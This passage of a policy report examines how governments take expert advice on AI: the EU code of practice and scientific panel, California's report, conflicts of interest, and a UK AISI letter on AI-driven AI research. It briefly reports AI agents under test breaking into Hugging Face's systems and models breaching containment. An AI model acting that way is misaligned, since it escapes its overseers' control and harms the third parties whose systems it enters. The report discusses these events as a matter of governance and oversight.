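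Industry had complaints too. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Other businesses asked the Commission to delay enforcement. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The request wasn't unreasonable, since the experts had delivered the text about two months late and companies had little more than three weeks between its publication and the start of their duties. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year, which gave companies time to adapt. The EU later postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk systems.

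The experts wrote the Code, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decided whether it was an adequate way to comply. They accepted it on 1 August 2025. A company can refuse to sign the Code, but it must then prove by other means that it complies, which may take more work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

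Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter.

Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, which academics had largely written, and that is more than voluntary principles usually achieve. The signatures are weak evidence of changed behaviour, though, because several of these companies already had safety frameworks that resembled parts of the Code. In July 2026, a year after the Code listed loss of control as a risk to assess, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission's power to fine providers took effect a few weeks later, so the incident shows little about how well the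 Code works when the Commission can enforce the duties behind it.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The Code's experts finished their work when they delivered the text. The AI Act also creates a permanent scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms after an open call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three members, if it has a suitable applicant and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

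Zenner criticised these quotas, which the member states had pressed for. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception that applies when expertise is missing. He also wanted the Commission to appoint people who had tested models outside the AI companies, and younger researchers with time to do the work.

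The membership of the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* suggests that the quotas did less damage than he feared. Every EU country has a member, yet the panel includes several people whose job is to test frontier models, such as Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research. The quotas are based on nationality, so they can be filled by the many European specialists who work abroad. For the same reason, they do little to guarantee variety. The University of Cambridge announced that three current and two former members of one Cambridge research centre had joined the panel. These five count towards the quotas of five different countries, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

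The panel has an unusual power for an advisory body. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. A majority of members must support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are full. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if the member leading the task has the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members.

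These thresholds protect companies from an alarm raised by a few people with a grudge or a pet theory, but they could hinder a warning in an emergency. The members best placed to recognise a dangerous model may be the five or six who have tested similar ones, and they would have to convince 25 others, many with different specialities. They could also struggle to get the evidence to persuade the majority, because the AI Office can refuse a request for information if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or sees a security risk.

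The panel also started late. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before it could use its full investigative powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The call for members ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, but the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*), so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to raise alerts.

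The panel made its first visible contribution that autumn. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether humans can still monitor advanced models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

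This is an advantage over most of the consultations described earlier. The companies must legally answer such requests and risk fines for misleading replies, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. They have no such duty to a professor who asks the same question at a workshop.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work on subjects including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission does not mention any qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's meetings.

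A United Nations panel responded publicly to the Hugging Face breach sooner. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel. It published a brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. The UN panel can publish quickly and speak to every government, while the EU panel can help question companies that are required to answer. A government would benefit from access to both.

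### California's working group

Although California is a state, many of the leading AI companies are headquartered there, and its expert group explained its revisions better than most national governments do. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. He then asked three people to lead a report on how the state should govern the technology: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He held no open call, and all the other writers came from the leaders' institutions.

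*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had a limited mandate that left the political choice to politicians, so it neither supports nor opposes any particular bill. It sets out principles for legislators on matters such as what companies should disclose, how to protect whistleblowers and how to decide which developers a law covers.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, named 24 outside reviewers and put a feedback form online. It received over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. That is a small response for a national consultation, but the balance between the sectors is unusually even, and the group could read every submission properly. It published the final report on 17 June.

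The final report has a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes. It lists the two separately, so the pairs below are approximate.

| What respondents said | What changed in the final report |
|---|---|
| Training compute is a flawed measure of risk; some still wanted thresholds based on it, others a stronger rejection | Stronger criticism of thresholds that use training compute alone |
| Disclosure rules should have a clear purpose and take account of their costs | More emphasis on disclosures that people can act on, and a warning that compulsory disclosure could conflict with free speech law |
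| Key terms for incident reporting lacked precise definitions | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports don't get lost |
| AI companies cooperate more than the tobacco and fossil fuel companies in the case studies | More discussion of incentives, including rewards for good conduct |

Bommasani and colleagues also admit that they still disagree with many of the criticisms, and they print them anyway.

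The account has gaps, though. The group promised respondents privacy, so readers can't tell whether a criticism came from a company or a campaigner. The authors say they revised the text because of "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change", so it's unclear which changes the submissions caused. They also left out the supportive comments to save space, so readers can't judge how common the criticisms were.

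The report influenced a law within months. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written the vetoed bill. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener added the publication and reporting requirements in July, after the final report had recommended measures of this kind, and said he was following its advice. The whistleblower protections did not come from the report, since they were in his bill before the draft appeared.

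The legislature followed only some of the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against using general measures of company size to decide whom a law covers, because a small company can build a risky model, but SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The report had also presented outside evaluation as a key way to make companies more open, but the law doesn't require independent audits. As in Australia and Canada, politicians more readily accepted advice that demanded less of companies, although in this case they turned some of it into binding law.

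### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also share the cost of a drafting group. Many governments jointly commission the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. These governments and bodies such as the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the independent chair, and a team of writers control the content. The British government provides the secretariat.

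The full report appears about once a year. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because AI changes a lot in a year, the writers also published two short updates, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and one in November 2025 on risk management. This division is sensible because the writers can weigh a whole body of research in the full report and use the updates to tell ministers what has changed since.

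The International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support, but its contributors are free to recommend them. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German research centre DFKI and served on the report's advisory panel, used the launch to call for a German AI safety institute (DFKI, *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, 2026). Officials should treat this as his own proposal, and one that might benefit a research centre like his.

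### Conflicts of interest

Groups that write rules or trigger investigations need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than workshops do, because one member's wording can become a legal requirement for companies. Four kinds of interest come up most often among AI experts.

| Interest | How it could bias advice | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A company funds the expert's research | She may worry about the next grant | Publish the amount and dates, and appoint enough members without such funding |
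| She has a second post, in a company or in the body she advises | She may protect one employer's position | Give up one post, or stay out of the overlapping work |
| She owns shares or options in an AI company | Lenient rules may make her richer | Sell them before joining |
| She needs the company's permission to study its models | Criticism may cost her access | Obtain access through a public body with legal powers |

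The EU panel's rules bar members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any other interest that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations, considers conflicts of interest when it assigns each task, and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

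The rules don't mention shares specifically, so a member presumably has to declare them but not necessarily sell them. The rules also refer only to the expert's own contracts, not to those of the expert's employer. This matters for people like Hobbhahn, because AI companies have given his employer, Apollo Research, access to unreleased models for testing.

A list of university affiliations does not replace a declaration of interests. The California report's title page lists Li under Stanford, and its list of reviewers places Ion Stoica at Berkeley. These affiliations are accurate, but Li also co-founded the AI company World Labs, and Stoica co-founded Databricks, which sells AI software. Both connections are public, and there is no sign that either affected the report, but legislators should be able to learn about them from the report itself.

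Some conflicts of interest don't involve companies. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became Lead Scientific Adviser at the AI Office. The Commission also lists him as a member of the panel meant to advise the office independently. Similarly, four of the 13 people who wrote the Code (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) sit on the panel. They know the Code well, but they would find it hard to tell the AI Office that their own text had failed. They could still explain what they meant by a clause and let other members judge whether it works.

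Agreement between these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on some of the same people. Bengio and Anderljung also reviewed the California draft, and Bengio leads or co-leads both the international report and the UN panel.

### The evidence on capture

Nobody seems to have measured how company ties affect the advice of AI panels. The closest research is a set of interviews with 17 AI policy experts in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024). Fifteen of them mentioned companies setting the agenda, and ten described capture through academia, for instance when companies fund research that suits them. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often these things happen or whether they change policy.

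Better data on financial conflicts of interest come from medicine. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15 years of votes by almost 1,400 members of the committees that advise the American government on new drugs. Compared with members without ties, those with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, and those who served on advisory boards only for that company had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

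The study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. A vote on one drug is also easier to influence than a long text with many authors. But if AI experts behave similarly, the most worrying member is the one who depends on a single company. A researcher with small grants from four rival developers may be less of a problem than her longer declaration of interests suggests. She may still favour the industry as a whole. The drug study couldn't detect that bias because the members weren't deciding how strictly to regulate all drug companies.

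Strictly excluding experts with ties to industry would deprive a panel of expertise, as it would an academy's committee. Zenner thinks that ties through research grants, testing contracts or policy work are acceptable if a decent number of the panel's members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. This is convincing for research grants and testing work, where the tie and the expertise tend to go together. It is much weaker for shares, because an expert can sell them without losing any knowledge.

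Disclosure takes little effort and lets outsiders look for bias, but it doesn't remove the bias and can make it worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Officials who receive a declaration should therefore act on it, for example by asking a second expert without the same tie to check the advice.

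Recusal, where a member stays out of a decision that affects her interests, works well when the decision concerns a single company. An EU panel member with a grant from one provider can stay out of an alert about that provider's model and still help with everything else. Recusal hardly works for a drafting group, because nearly every clause of a safety code affects every large developer. A member with shares in one of them would have to miss most of the meetings. Governments should therefore settle financial conflicts before they appoint a drafting group, but for a standing panel they can leave more of these conflicts to case-by-case recusal.

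## Getting advice in days from government AI institutes

Panel members usually have other jobs, and few of them can study a model before its release. A government that employs AI researchers in its own institute can avoid both problems. The institute can start testing when a developer provides a new model and give a minister early findings within days.

Companies are also more likely to show an unreleased model to one state body than to every university that asks, though they can still refuse. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). LBC reported in September that AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

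Institute staff can hold security clearances, which lets them compare test results with intelligence that ministers can't share with a professor. DSIT announced in February 2025, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has also tested models continuously since November 2023, so its staff can tell a minister whether a new result is a sudden jump or part of a trend.

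### Three institutes and their academics

Britain's AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times the size.

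| Institute | Funding | Main ways of reaching outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AISI | Roughly $80 million a year | Grants, posts for academics, joint papers, free testing software |
| United States, CAISSI | $10 million a year | Requests for comment, a consortium of outside organisations |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years at its launch in 2024 | A C$27 million research programme run through CIFAR |

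Canada's institute relies most on academics. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, manages more than half of the institute's original money, and law professor Catherine Régis and computer science professor Nicolas Papernot direct the programme. Researchers propose many of the projects themselves and can publish results that embarrass the government. But grants take months to award and longer to produce results, so a minister who needs an answer within days has to rely on the institute's own staff. The C$50 million in the 2026 national strategy should help with urgent questions.

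The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research. It warns in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that AI's capabilities are outgrowing the available safeguards. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the scheme had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Its funders include CIFAR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so some academics now receive money partly from companies whose models they may need to criticise.

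Academics also work inside AISI. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, both Oxford professors, have served as research directors. Institute staff and university researchers together tested how well 19 AI models could change the political views of almost 77,000 people in Britain, and the journal Science published the study in December 2025. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations, which lets outsiders repeat some of its tests.

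The American centre has made more use of written comments. In July 2024 it published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models and allowed about six weeks for comments. It released a revised draft in January 2025 and asked for comments again. In January 2026 it issued a request for information on the security of AI agents. Asking for written comments works well for guidance that companies will use for years, but it is too slow for a prime minister who has to answer MPs' questions the next day.

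### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham in four pages about AI systems that help build their successors. They drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia.

Their argument holds even if people still do some of the research. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so officials and independent researchers may learn about new abilities late. The directors warned that signs of AI improving itself might become available only after the process had started, according to UA.News' *British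 PM to create AI committee*.

The evidence for this argument varies in how easily an outsider could check it.

| Claim in the letter | Source of the evidence | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | Only with the company's records |
| An average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents doing nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day early in the year | OpenAI | Only with the company's records |
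| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | AISI's tests and other research | Partly, with published tests and models |
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | The directors' judgement | By challenging the reasoning |

The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the companies' own estimates, and that Anthropic hadn't recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. They said shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They didn't know when development would speed up, or by how much.

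Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees, on 30 November. He read out the directors' statement that it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But the main judgement he read out contained no probability. One MP could take "could advance faster" to mean a 5% chance and another a 60% chance, and they would probably want different policies. AISI could have asked several of its researchers for private estimates and given Burnham the range.

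Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street cited another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much of it would go to AISI.

Burnham evidently took much of his language from the letter, but it is harder to tell how much it affected his decisions. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised"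 about AI.

### Standards for the Miami meeting

AISI had about two weeks to publish details of the promised international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami. Inc. Russia describes the planned drafts as voluntary industry standards for monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk.

The Miami agenda already included the Carolina Principles, an American proposal that asks governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. G20 governments unanimously endorsed the principles in September, and Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that leaders would be asked to adopt them formally in December. Voluntary technical standards don't contradict the principles, but Burnham's proposal for independent checks on developers would be harder to reconcile with them if governments needed a new body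 to enforce the checks.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, says that few people knew what form the Manchester Compact would take, and that Burnham was expected to begin private talks around the Miami meeting rather than press for an agreement there. He hopes to conclude the agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). So although AISI had a very short deadline for its first draft, others had almost a year to improve it.

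### Whether outside academics had a say

There is no public evidence that AISI asked outside academics to review the letter. The government's announcement names AISI and the company leaders as those Burnham had consulted, and Inc. Russia's account mentions companies and independent research organisations but no university reviewers. Academics influenced the advice indirectly, through the research AISI uses and the people it employs. The directors may also have consulted a few professors privately.

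10 Downing Street says AISI will publish the standards "for discussion", but doesn't say whether researchers may comment, when comments would be due or who would respond. The discussion could be only between governments.

Companies have several other chances to be heard. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended an event with King Charles III at which the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles for responsible AI. The principles came from an earlier meeting of AI leaders in Scotland, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. They are separate from AISI's standards, but both deal with human control and openness. Researchers who want the standards to include stricter tests would benefit from a similarly clear opportunity to be heard.

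### What the government gives up

A letter written for a hearing can't go through journal review. The persuasion study by AISI and university researchers took about five months to go from preprint to publication in Science. Colleagues at AISI may have checked the letter carefully, but people who work together often share assumptions, and nobody outside AISI had the chance to find a mistake before Burnham used the letter in Parliament.

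Confidential data also makes later checking difficult. Anthropic has said that it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, so the 26% figure depends partly on one AI system's assessment of another. The figure could still be right, and the rise from under 1% is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error. But university researchers can't re-rate the tasks to measure that error. The companies could also have shared only the data that suited them, and AISI would have no legal power to demand the rest.

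AISI also depends on the companies for access to the models it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A director who publicly accused a developer of recklessness might lose access to its models. There is no evidence that this fear affected the November letter, which made uncomfortable reading for the companies.

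Ministers can influence the advice before anyone writes it, by choosing what the institute studies. In 2023 the government wanted it to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. When DSIT renamed the institute in February 2025, the department said the institute would not focus on bias. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle fairly described the staff as scientists, not politicians, but a politician had just narrowed what they study. A prime minister who relies on the institute will hear more about AI-assisted weapons than about an algorithm that wrongly stops someone's benefits.

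Officials may also find it hard to recommend a policy that their minister has avoided. The directors noted that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their limits. Less than two weeks earlier, a Commons committee had asked for a law to deal with such gaps, whereas AISI was preparing voluntary standards. The directors may sincerely prefer standards because these are faster to write.

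The American centre has had more serious political trouble. According to Transformer, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November it had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this would make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings.

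Fast advice can also have little effect. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration blocked them, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Political advisers and business leaders had more. By contrast, AISI had close links with the top of government. In July its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This makes it easier for a prime minister to hear the evidence, but harder for outsiders to distinguish AISI's assessments from policy advice.

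An institute that answers the Prime Minister over a weekend may respond more slowly to everyone else. In September 2026 the Commons business committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs were unavailable. The committee said it needed the meeting to finish gathering evidence for its inquiry into AI and work.

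### Checking the advice afterwards

Publication is the quickest remedy. Burnham had AISI publish the letter within a day, so researchers could compare his statements with the directors' wording and challenge their reasoning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government at first kept the membership of SAGE, its emergency scientific advisory group, secret. After criticism, it published a list of participants in May 2020, and it also released minutes and papers. Outsiders could then see which disciplines the group had lacked.

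AISI should also publish as much of the supporting evidence as it safely can. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends from two years of testing frontier models. A short annex to each urgent letter could similarly list which claims rest on AISI's own tests, which on company data and which on judgement. For company data, AISI could state whether its staff had seen the underlying records or only the totals.

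Two or three outside academics with security clearance could read the confidential material within a week and publish a page on whether it supports the conclusions. AISI has had outside advisers before, since it began with an external advisory board that included experts in national security and computer science. The reviewers shouldn't hold AISI grants or depend on it for access to models, though this would rule out some of the best-qualified people.

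An academy can take on the wider question over the following weeks. In the summer of 2020, the government's chief scientific adviser asked the Academy of Medical Sciences how bad the coming winter could be. The academy's group of 37 experts reported in July, early enough for hospitals to prepare. For AI, the Royal Society could examine whether faster coding by AI systems speeds up the development of better ones, since limited computing power or slow experiments might reduce the gain. It could do much of that work without confidential data.

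A short call for evidence would suit the new standards. AISI could publish its draft before the Miami meeting, label it as unreviewed and give researchers six weeks after the meeting to comment, as the American centre did with its misuse guidelines in 2024. It could then publish a revised draft early in 2027, long before the Manchester summit, and explain each change. The most useful question for researchers would be how a developer could meet every standard and still lose control of a model.
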